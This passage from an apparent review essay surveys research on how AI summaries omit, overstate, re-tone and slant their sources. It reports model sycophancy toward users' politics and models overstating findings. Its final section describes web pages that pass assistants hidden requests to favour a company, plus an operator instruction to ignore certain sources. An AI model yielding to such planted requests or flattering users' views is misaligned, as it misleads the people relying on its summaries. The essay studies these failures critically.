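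This calculation assumes that each round loses a new 20%. If every model ranked points the same way, the first would remove the lowest-ranked points and the later ones might remove nothing more. About 80% would then survive, but the missing 20% would be the same kind of material every time. The evidence on repeated runs suggests that real systems fall between these two cases.

Information can also be lost before a model starts writing. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated appointments in which interpreters left out part of what someone had said. Of nine such omissions, one AI scribe repeated six in its notes and another repeated seven. When all kinds of interpreter error were counted, the scribes repeated most of those made in interpreting patients but only two or three out of ten made in interpreting clinicians, perhaps because they could also use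 the clinician's original words. Video can also help reduce omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that received video of simulated medication histories omitted only 10 of 2,160 items.

A system can sometimes recover lost information if it has another source for it. Anderson and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the scribes' significant transcription errors affected the final note. A model that receives only someone else's summary can't recover the missing points unless it can infer them or learned them in training.

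### When an omission matters

Every summary omits something, and human writers omit a great deal. In the hospital records used for *OmitEHR*, clinicians' own summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences in the notes and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. Most of this omission is sensible, because hospital notes contain a lot of routine material. But clinicians also leave out important facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes an AI-assisted check of 98 clinician-written notes against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omission as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation.

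Experts also leave things out when they read research papers. In the study of cancer papers, each model left out between 64 and 68 points that the experts had included. The models also included between 51 and 62 points that the papers supported but the experts had left out. Treating the experts' answers as complete would have made the models look worse than they were.

The clinical audits don't show that AI scribes leave out more than clinicians do, because neither the three audits nor the census by Fox and colleagues counted omissions in clinicians' notes on the same consultations. Fox and colleagues cite several direct comparisons. In one, 30 raters scored the notes of 11 AI scribes below those of 18 people on every part of a quality scale. But in another study they cite, two raters using that scale on the same notes hardly agreed, so the comparison isn't strong evidence either.

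A better test is whether the missing fact would change what the reader decides. Anderson and colleagues came close to this by having two clinicians rate the possible harm of each error. Each case had an average of 16.4 errors, of which 3.0 could have caused moderate or severe harm. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's allergy to aspirin. The one error that the clinicians thought could be fatal combined an omission with a change of meaning. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, but the note left out the drug and the dose and recorded only that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would follow if tests confirmed an infection.

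This test is difficult to apply without knowing the reader's question. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that two AI models agreed little more than chance would predict when they rated the importance of the same clinical details. Agreement was much better in a later comparison that used different models and written criteria based on clinical consequences. Even with such criteria, a detail's importance depends on the reader. Leaving out an aspirin allergy makes no difference to someone checking the note for an appointment date, but it could be disastrous when a doctor is deciding what to prescribe.

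## How summaries change the strength, emphasis and tone of a source

In the pneumonia case, the AI scribe weakened the doctor's order for hospital admission by recording it as something to consider. Summaries of research more often strengthen findings than weaken them.

### From "was effective" to "is effective"

A trial report might conclude that a drug "was effective in this study", and a summary might shorten this to "the drug is effective". This small change in wording makes the finding seem to apply to anyone who might take the drug, when the report's conclusion covers only a particular group of patients, at a particular dose, for the length of the trial.

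Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for changes like this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The source texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. The researchers classed a text's conclusions as "generalized" if they did at least one of the following:

- described a result as true of a whole category, without a number or a word such as "many" (linguists call this a generic statement)
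- gave a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

In one abstract, a procedure for patients with severely restricted blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Another abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the body mass index result, and added a claim of safety that the original conclusion didn't make.

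To get an overall rate, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the abstracts:

overgeneralization = share of summaries with generalized conclusions − share of abstracts with generalized conclusions

For the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had generalized conclusions, the increase depended on the model and on the request (figures in percentage points):

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
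|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The three models that overgeneralized most often did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect. Summaries rarely made a conclusion more cautious. When given a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of 100 conclusions and narrowed three.

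The models had the most chances to overgeneralize when summarizing medical abstracts. In the general science journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had generalized conclusions, so a summary could seldom be broader than its source by this measure.

The instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies" made most models more likely to produce generalized conclusions, and it nearly doubled the odds across the whole test. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may backfire in the same way as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They tried only one accuracy instruction, and it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is a poor reason to stop asking for accuracy.

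The researchers also classified claims by their grammar, so a general claim counts even if the summary softens it with "suggests". They did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" for patients with established cardiovascular disease, which the researchers list as an overgeneralization. A doctor would probably act the same way on either version, but leaving out the dulaglutide doses could matter a good deal.

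### How people and models read general statements

The harm from replacing "was" with "is" depends on whether readers notice the difference. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Each conclusion had a generic version, a past-tense version and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also gave the conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 chats each.

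Participants rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower than the generic ones, and the hedged versions 0.30 points narrower, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". These effects are modest. Participants also found the past tense very slightly more credible, so a writer gains no trust by dropping it.

Expertise made a similar difference. Psychologists rated the generic statements 0.32 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points narrower. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands. The models rated the statements broader than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by 0.25 points and DeepSeek by 0.53. ChatGPT-5 also rated their credibility more than a point higher than laypeople did.

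When people were asked how to report a statistically significant result of medium size, 64% chose "this study suggests that" the treatment is effective, and only 6% chose the unqualified "is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices mostly matched people's. But a model's survey answers may not predict how it writes, and the earlier DeepSeek model had overgeneralized heavily in its summaries.

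### What newer models do

Peters and Chin-Yee collected their latest summaries in March 2025, and the models that wrote them all now have successors. Outdated models are a common problem in research on AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published evaluations, found that many papers test older or cheaper models than their titles and abstracts imply. Papers about overgeneralization can also lead readers to apply their findings to models that were not tested.

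Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested five somewhat newer or smaller models, including gpt-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, on rewriting single sentences. This is an easier task than summarizing, because the model has little reason to leave anything out. The researchers defined the change in certainty as:

change = certainty of the rewritten text − certainty of the original

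A positive value means the rewritten sentence sounds more certain. In practice, an LLM judge compared the two sentences directly, twice, reversing their order the second time.

When the models paraphrased scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of them. When asked to write as if for *The New York Times*, they changed 44.3% to 75.3%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Two models used phrases typical of science journalism, such as "scientists have discovered", which state findings without hedges such as "may". The rates were lower for sentences from radiology reports, and lowest (12.5% to 26.8%) when the models simplified those sentences for patients.

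One radiology report gave lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, but Qwen3's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Such changes became more common with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain in its first paraphrase, and 40% by the fifth. A finding that passes through several summaries could therefore lose its caveats and sound more certain.

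These rates are imprecise because people disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 raters, agreement was low (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The LLM judge matched the group's average view better than a typical rater did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human rater. But the "up to 75%" figure includes many changes that some readers wouldn't notice.

The results from Belem and colleagues also qualify two pieces of advice from the 2025 study. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended setting a model's temperature to zero, after finding that this cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, and at zero the model always picks the most probable next word. In the later tests, choosing words this way made changes in certainty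 more common. The tasks and models differ, so the safest conclusion is that no setting reliably fixes the problem.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), the most recent evidence, examines how AI answers report whether a question has been studied. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 research questions from newly accepted papers to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. The answers made the questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. In all six frontier systems, the rate of correct judgments exceeded the rate of clear reports by 30 to 90 percentage points. When a question had been studied and the systems had the papers that answered it, 88% to 100% of their ordinary answers reported this correctly.

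Poor comprehension can't be the main cause, because the models recognized most of their overstatements when asked to check them against the full papers. Among 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps, so better models alone may not solve the problem. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may overstate because the people who rate their answers during training prefer confident and widely applicable ones, but neither study tested this.

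### Measuring tone and emphasis

The tone and emphasis rates reported earlier, 21.86% and 5.94%, come from the first version of the work by Alessa and colleagues. The revised version, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, adds two newer models and raises the averages to 26.42% and 10.12%. The measures are simple:

tone-change rate = summaries whose tone label differs from the source's ÷ all summaries

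early-emphasis rate = summaries at least 0.05 more similar to the source's first third than to its middle third ÷ all summaries

A program measures similarity by turning each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and comparing the lists. The highest possible score is 1.

| Model | Tone changed, product reviews | Tone changed, news interviews | Early emphasis, product reviews | Early emphasis, news interviews |
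|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The last two rows show the added models and come from Alessa and colleagues' replies to their peer reviewers. Both models changed the tone of news interviews far more often than the older models did, and both put much more weight on the opening of the text.

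In the first version's results, the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral. It affected 6.2% to 7.4% of reviews for three of the models and 21.2% for Phi-3-mini. A shopper who relied on these summaries would underestimate how enthusiastic customers were. Summaries changed 8.9% to 13.1% of news interviews from negative to neutral and 7.3% to 8.6% from neutral to negative.

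Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels, and in a check on 500 product reviews it matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. Suppose it mislabels 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong labels. Even if no summary changed the tone at all, the two labels would still differ in about 15% of cases:

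1 − (0.92² + 2 × 0.04²) ≈ 0.15

That would explain the whole rate for Llama-3-8B on product reviews. The true share of false alarms is probably lower, because a model that mislabels a review will often mislabel its summary in the same way. Labelling errors on this scale also can't explain rates above 40%.

A change of sentiment label can also be slight. One customer praised a tablet's apps and appearance, complained about its storage and battery, and returned it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5-turbo's summary of it negative. The summary mentioned the apps and the complaints but left out that the customer enjoyed the tablet "most of the time". A negative summary is arguably fair, since the customer returned the tablet. A purchase experiment in the revised paper found that other changes of tone affect readers.

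The emphasis measure is weaker. Alessa and colleagues call the 0.05 threshold a simple heuristic, and the measure ignores the last third of the text. When they made Llama-3-8B give each third of a review about the same space, its early-emphasis rate rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, which is hard to explain if the measure tracks how much space the opening gets. The measure also treats every part of an interview as equally important. The area chair who oversaw the peer review objected: "If this were true, there would be no point in summarization." Presenters often open an interview by outlining the subject, and a good summary would resemble that outline.

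### When the order of documents matters

The order of documents can also affect emphasis when a model summarizes several of them. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets grouped by dialect could favour whichever group came first. If a search system gives a model pages in ranked order, the ranking might therefore influence both which pages are included and how much of the answer is based on each one.

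This effect varies. According to research reviewed in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning of their input and others the end, and the pattern changes with the task and the length of the text. One of the reviewed studies found that position made little difference in practical retrieval systems. These differences may explain why *FABLES* and the study by Alessa and colleagues differ on which end of a text gets too much emphasis.

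Most tests of how a document's position affects a model measure something narrower than emphasis. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.2 and other models by placing the one document that answers a question at different points among 20 and checking whether the model still answers correctly. A model could answer correctly wherever that document appears and still give the first document most of the space in a summary.

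### Calmer news

The best evidence on tone in current products comes from a study of web browsers with built-in summarizers. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarize 13,777 articles from 15 US news outlets, then used language models and other software to label the emotions in each article and summary.

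| Emotion | Reduced, when the article had it | Added, when the article did not |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The summaries were generally calmer than the articles, and much less angry. The reduction in anger varied by browser, with Edge toning down 73% of angry articles and Comet 42%. The result for fear is less clear. If articles without fear were more than about twice as common as articles with it, the summarizers would have added fear to more articles than they removed it from.

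Xia and colleagues count reduced anger as an improvement, and it often is, for instance when a reporter has used loaded language about a routine vote. But anger can also be part of the evidence. If the council's report on the speed limit quoted furious bus passengers, a calm summary would report the two-minute delay accurately but leave the councillor unaware of how angry the passengers were.

In an average summary, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest could not be verified from it. In a close reading of 90 summaries, the researchers found that errors came mainly from imprecise rewording or added background, and rarely from pure invention. This kind of check would not catch a summary that differs from its source only in having a calmer tone.

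Training may explain the calmer tone. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that as models train on human preferences, their summaries become more accurate but lose intensifiers and judgemental adjectives. A model trained only on example summaries might keep the phrase "deeply concerning", but replace it with a plain statement of fact after preference training. The same general method improved coverage in work by Stiennon and colleagues, so it may reduce omissions while also flattening tone.

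However, language models don't always make the tone of a text calmer. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models revising people's essays increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. The calmer tone seems to come more from summarizing, or perhaps from summarizing news, than from the models themselves.

### Compared with human writers

When people revised the same kind of essay, they barely changed its emotional language. Neither Alessa and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues had people summarize the same texts, so there is no similar baseline for the tone of summaries. When a peer reviewer raised this objection, Alessa and colleagues replied that companies use AI at a scale where human summarizers are not an option. That is a fair point about deployment, but it does not show whether a 26% rate of tone change is unusual.

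Peters and Chin-Yee directly compared the strength of claims in human and AI summaries. They took 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch* and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize them too. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

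Odds are the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion divided by the share without one, so an odds ratio of 4.85 can reflect a much smaller ratio between the percentages. If 30% of the human summaries had a generalized conclusion, the AI figure would be about 68%, a little over twice as high. The comparison left out the Claude models, whose summaries had stayed closest to the abstracts.

*Journal Watch* sets a high standard, and most people get their science from less careful writers. Belem and colleagues cite studies suggesting that human writers inflate around 30% of scientific findings in press releases, news and social media. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate than experts writing for their peers. A doctor who switches from *Journal Watch* to a chatbot probably gets less careful summaries, but someone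 who would otherwise have read a press release may lose little, or even gain if the chatbot works from the paper itself.

Scientists also exaggerate in their own summaries. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to judge the strength of papers' main results from different sections. In some fields, the model usually judged the result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where authors tend to put their doubts. The test used one model and one publisher's journals. Many papers are behind paywalls, and a system that can read only the abstract will overstate any result the abstract exaggerates, even if it keeps all the abstract's caveats.

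## Summaries that favour a side

A summary can favour one side of a dispute without anyone intending it to. A drug company would welcome a summary that changed "was effective" to "is effective", but the models that made this change had no stake in the drug. A summary can also favour a side because the model adapts to the user's opinion, because someone with an interest in the answer has influenced the model, or because training rewarded it for winning approval. Readers can seldom identify the cause from the text alone. A councillor who reads only about the fall in collisions can't tell whether the model usually puts benefits first, adapted to her apparent support for the speed limit, or followed an instruction from a road-safety campaign.

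### Two standards of balance

Anyone who calls a summary slanted needs a standard of balance, and researchers use at least two that conflict. Suppose 100 residents write to the council about the 20 mph limit. Seventy support it, ten want it only near schools and twenty oppose it. Three models each write a ten-sentence summary of the letters, with every sentence giving one group's view:

| Summary | Support | Schools only | Oppose | Equality gap | Distance from the letters |
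|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The equality gap tests whether each view gets the same space:

equality gap = largest group's share of the summary − smallest group's share

The last column tests whether each view gets space in proportion to its support. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving from "support" to "schools only" counts as one step, and from "support" to "oppose" as two. To get from the letters to summary B, 20% of the text has to move one step and 10% has to move two:

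0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4

Summary A is perfect by the second standard, proportion, and mediocre by the first, while Summary B is the reverse. Summary C leaves out the people who want the limit only near schools, yet it scores better on proportion than B, which includes everyone. No summary can score perfectly on both standards unless the groups in the source are the same size.

The better standard depends on what the councillor wants to know. If she wants to know how popular the limit is, B will mislead her. If she wants to know what objections she has to answer, proportion is a poor guide, because one letter from an ambulance driver about slower emergency calls could matter more than fifty about the street feeling nicer. Both standards also apply only to the sources supplied. If a search system supplies eight articles from one side and two from the other, a summary that splits its space 80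 to 20 is proportional.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) applied both standards to 13 open models that summarized groups of news articles. Each group covered one event and included at least one article each from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. A classifier estimated the political leaning of the summaries. The models consistently gave centrist views too little space and partisan views too much, and no family of models did well on all five of the study's measures. The largest models were often less fair than the medium-sized ones.

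Asking the models to be fair helped only partly. Step-by-step instructions to represent several viewpoints gave the most consistent improvement, but with every kind of fairness instruction, the summaries named fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. The models all belong to older families (Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5). The source labels are also crude because they describe whole outlets, so a dry report of a vote counts as right-wing if a right-wing outlet published it.

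### Republicans and Democrats in news summaries

The browser summarizers that calmed the tone of the news also made some of it less partisan. Xia and colleagues found that summaries were less slanted than the originals for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, while 94.7% of neutral articles stayed neutral. On this measure, every browser except Edge treated the two sides almost alike. Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones.

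The difference was clearer in attitudes to the parties. The summarizers neutralized 34.9% of articles favourable to Democrats and 33.3% of articles hostile to them. For Republicans, they neutralized 41.2% of favourable articles but only 22.6% of hostile ones. Republicans could reasonably object that favourable articles about their party were neutralized almost twice as often as hostile ones.

The percentages leave out articles that moved the other way, from neutral to favourable or hostile. Totals for all 13,777 articles include those too:

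| | Favourable to Republicans | Hostile to Republicans | Hostile items per favourable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles | 835 | 4,203 | 5.0 |
| Comet summaries | 717 | 3,569 | 5.0 |
| Chrome summaries | 652 | 3,391 | 5.2 |
| Edge summaries | 470 | 3,371 | 7.2 |

Taken together, Comet's summaries have about the same balance of praise and criticism as the articles they summarise. Chrome's summaries shift the balance slightly, and Edge's shift it a lot.

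Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their summaries for an explanation. Praise often took the form of flattering wording or one-sided quotation, which is easily lost when a model rewrites the text. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so a summary without it would have had little content. Hostility to Democrats also tended to be a side theme in articles that praised Republicans, whereas hostility to Republicans was usually an article's only theme. A summarizer with no preference between the parties could therefore produce much of this pattern. Errors by the labelling model may add to it. In a check on 25 articles and their summaries, its labels for attitudes to Republicans matched human labels 82% of the time, compared with 92% for Democrats. If the model wrongly labels a neutral article as favourable, the summary will appear to have toned it down.

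Edge's behaviour is harder to excuse. It usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but it introduced them as "neutral" instead for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. In one case, Comet's summary described an article as arguing that it was misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge's described it as discussing whether Trump was responsible. Edge's summary is more neutral in tone but less accurate about what the writer thought.

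*When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2025), an earlier study, found a lean in the same direction. Using 20,344 news articles on five disputed issues, it found that several well-known models favoured Democratic positions. The differences on its index were greatest for gun control (9.49%) and healthcare (6.14%). Even these are not large, and any such index depends on assumptions about which words belong to which party.

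Swapping names avoids some of these arguments about balance. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, a 2023 paper, replaced Trump with Biden in articles, and vice versa, and compared the summaries. In one case, the summarizer PEGASUS reported coronavirus cases and deaths in federal prisons when the article named Trump. When the article named Biden, the summary omitted the number of deaths and blamed the government's "callous indifference to human life". PEGASUS is long out of date, but the method is still good. If only the name in the source changes, the source's own balance can't explain a change in emphasis. Some differences may still be legitimate, because the same sentence can mean different things about two politicians with different records.

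### Unusual opinions in public consultations

Governments and citizens' assemblies collect far more comments than officials can read, so summarizing them is an obvious use for AI. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a separate model on ratings from 4,500 people to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well a summary captures one person's opinion.

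For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries captured the views of people who said yes less well than everyone else's. The gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for an open question about how AI had changed people's lives. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only about 0.07.

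The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs could restart conversations about race. The average gap was 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When they picked people at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

Of the people who felt they were in a minority or held unusual views, fewer than one in ten did both. Many who felt they were in a minority had written something quite common, often that they weren't sure, and many with unusual views didn't think of themselves as unusual. The models may therefore neglect people for two separate reasons, hesitant wording and rare content. Leaving out rare content is partly unavoidable. A short summary of 1,000 opinions is no worse for omitting that one respondent used AI for help with brewing kombucha. But a rare objection to a policy matters more,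 because a consultation exists partly to find problems that officials hadn't thought of.

The scoring model is imprecise, with a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. The general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges did much worse, and none exceeded 0.4 on any measure. Averages over many opinions are more reliable than the score for one summary. The results also fit older research, cited by Huang and colleagues, in which summaries of tweets and other opinions under-represented minority groups.

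### What European broadcasters found in news answers

The best-known test of news answers covers slant along with much else. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them. News reports often quote that figure, but most of the problems had nothing to do with taking sides:

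| Type of significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% |
| Opinion or slant added to a broadcaster's reporting | 6% |

The last two rows measure slant most directly, but missing context can also favour a side. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, though its source was an interview with a Czech politician. When asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, it gave the White House's explanation without mentioning that several economists had disputed it. Gemini told a Swedish user that the broadcaster SVT had criticised Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported others' criticism.

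These errors don't consistently favour one political side. A model that drops "according to" strengthens whichever side its source quoted, so it is important for a summary to keep attributions. They are easy to cut because they are only a few words long.

Some of the ratings depend on a strict idea of impartiality. Dutch evaluators objected when ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change", because some people would call the same measures inadequate or harmful. A public broadcaster may have to avoid the word "positive" there, but many readers would not call it slanted. Strictness also varied between broadcasters. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% to 67%, and from 1% to 17% for opinion presented as fact. The EBU warns against reading these as differences between countries, since each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers. The evaluators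 were also judging how AI tools that compete for their audience had used their work.

On the BBC's own questions, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier BBC test. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures. All four products have changed a great deal since the test. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, sometimes in ways that lend credibility to conspiracy theories.

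### Whether a summary follows the user's opinion

Language models tend to agree with the people they are talking to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reviews earlier work in which larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, agreed more with a user's stated politics. It also cites evidence that training on human preferences can make sycophancy worse.

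*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can slant its answers towards a user's politics. It can agree with an opinion the user states or, if the user gives only an identity such as "I'm a conservative", infer what such people believe and move towards that. The study varies the two separately and finds that a model's political position shifts with the conversation. A conservative with an atypical view could therefore get an answer slanted towards an opinion they don't hold.

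ChatGPT can fit its answers to a user's politics even when the question doesn't mention them. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers changed to fit the politics ChatGPT had inferred. When it had no information about the user's politics, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

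These studies cover answers in general, where the model can draw on anything it knows. A summary is limited to what the source contains, though the model can still choose among the source's points. In an older experiment that is closer to summarising, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked AI assistants to comment on the same argument or poem and varied only what the user thought of it. The comments were more positive when the user liked the text and more negative when they disliked it. The assistants tested are now several generations old.

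Models summarize the same document differently for different readers. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had five models write plain-language summaries of medical reviews, with and without a profile of the reader's background and health knowledge. The profile made GPT-5.2's summaries more useful but somewhat less faithful. They covered 56.4% of the questions readers had about the review, up from 42.5%, but the share of claims that the review supported fell from 97.6% to 95.2%, and to 92.3% when the researchers wrote the profile as a first-person story. The profiles did not include the reader's opinion of the treatment, which matters most for slant.

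Other systems do this kind of tailoring deliberately. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that writes four versions of an explanation in different styles and chooses the one that suits the reader, while keeping the verdict and evidence the same. *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025) also adapts what the summary covers. Its system infers what a person cares about by comparing their past reviews with other people's reviews of the same products. This makes sense for tablet reviews, where one buyer wants to know about the battery and another about the screen. Applied to the council's report, the same method would give a cyclist the collision figures and a bus passenger the delays. Both would get true, relevant facts, but each might then find it hard to understand why the other disagreed.

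None of these studies includes the most direct test, which would be to give a model the six findings on the speed limit, vary only what the user says about speed limits, and record which findings appear in the summary. There is good reason to expect some effect, but no basis for saying how large it is.

The broadcasters' study shows how easily this question gets confused. When asked whether Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT told a Canadian broadcaster that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that the main target was the European Union. The EBU presents this as different "facts" for different users, but the answers came from different assistants, and each had been asked to use that broadcaster's own reporting. Either difference could explain the result. A guide that the EBU published with the study lists sycophancy among the faults that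 developers should fix.

### Operators, advertisers and site owners

A company that offers an AI product can add its own instructions, which users usually don't see. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and xAI removed it. An instruction like this limits which sources the chatbot uses, so the answer can still be completely faithful to the sources that remain.

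Users discovered that instruction because Grok would repeat it when asked. Outsiders can usually see only the output. Edge's repeated promises of a "neutral" summary might come from an instruction by Microsoft, from training or from a safety filter, and Xia and colleagues could not tell which. Having only the output also makes it hard to trace political pressure on AI companies. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which includes a test of seven chatbots, argues that chatbots have historically leaned liberal, sometimes by design. It also warns that companies might make them more conservative to please officials in the Trump administration. Outsiders could find it hard to tell whether such a change corrected an old slant or introduced a new one in the other direction, because people disagree about where the middle is.

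Advertising gives companies another reason to shape answers. Google has put ads in some AI Overviews since 2024, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, promising that they would not influence the answers. Payment might affect which products a summary mentions, and a reader could not detect that from a single answer. A labelled ad beside the summary does not slant the summary itself.

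Website owners can influence AI summaries by changing the pages the model reads. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari et al., 2024) found that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to 40%, and an industry now sells this service. Much of this work is as legitimate as writing a clear headline, and it can help readers if it leads sites to state their evidence plainly. But it favours organizations that can pay for it, so a manufacturer's account of its product may reach the summary while a small patients' group's account does not.

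Some attempts to influence AI assistants are plainly deceptive. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put buttons on web pages that offered an AI summary of the page but also passed the assistant a hidden request to favour the company in future. The user would have no reason to connect a later recommendation with a summary requested weeks before. The researchers did not establish how often such requests succeed, and AI companies have added defences against them.

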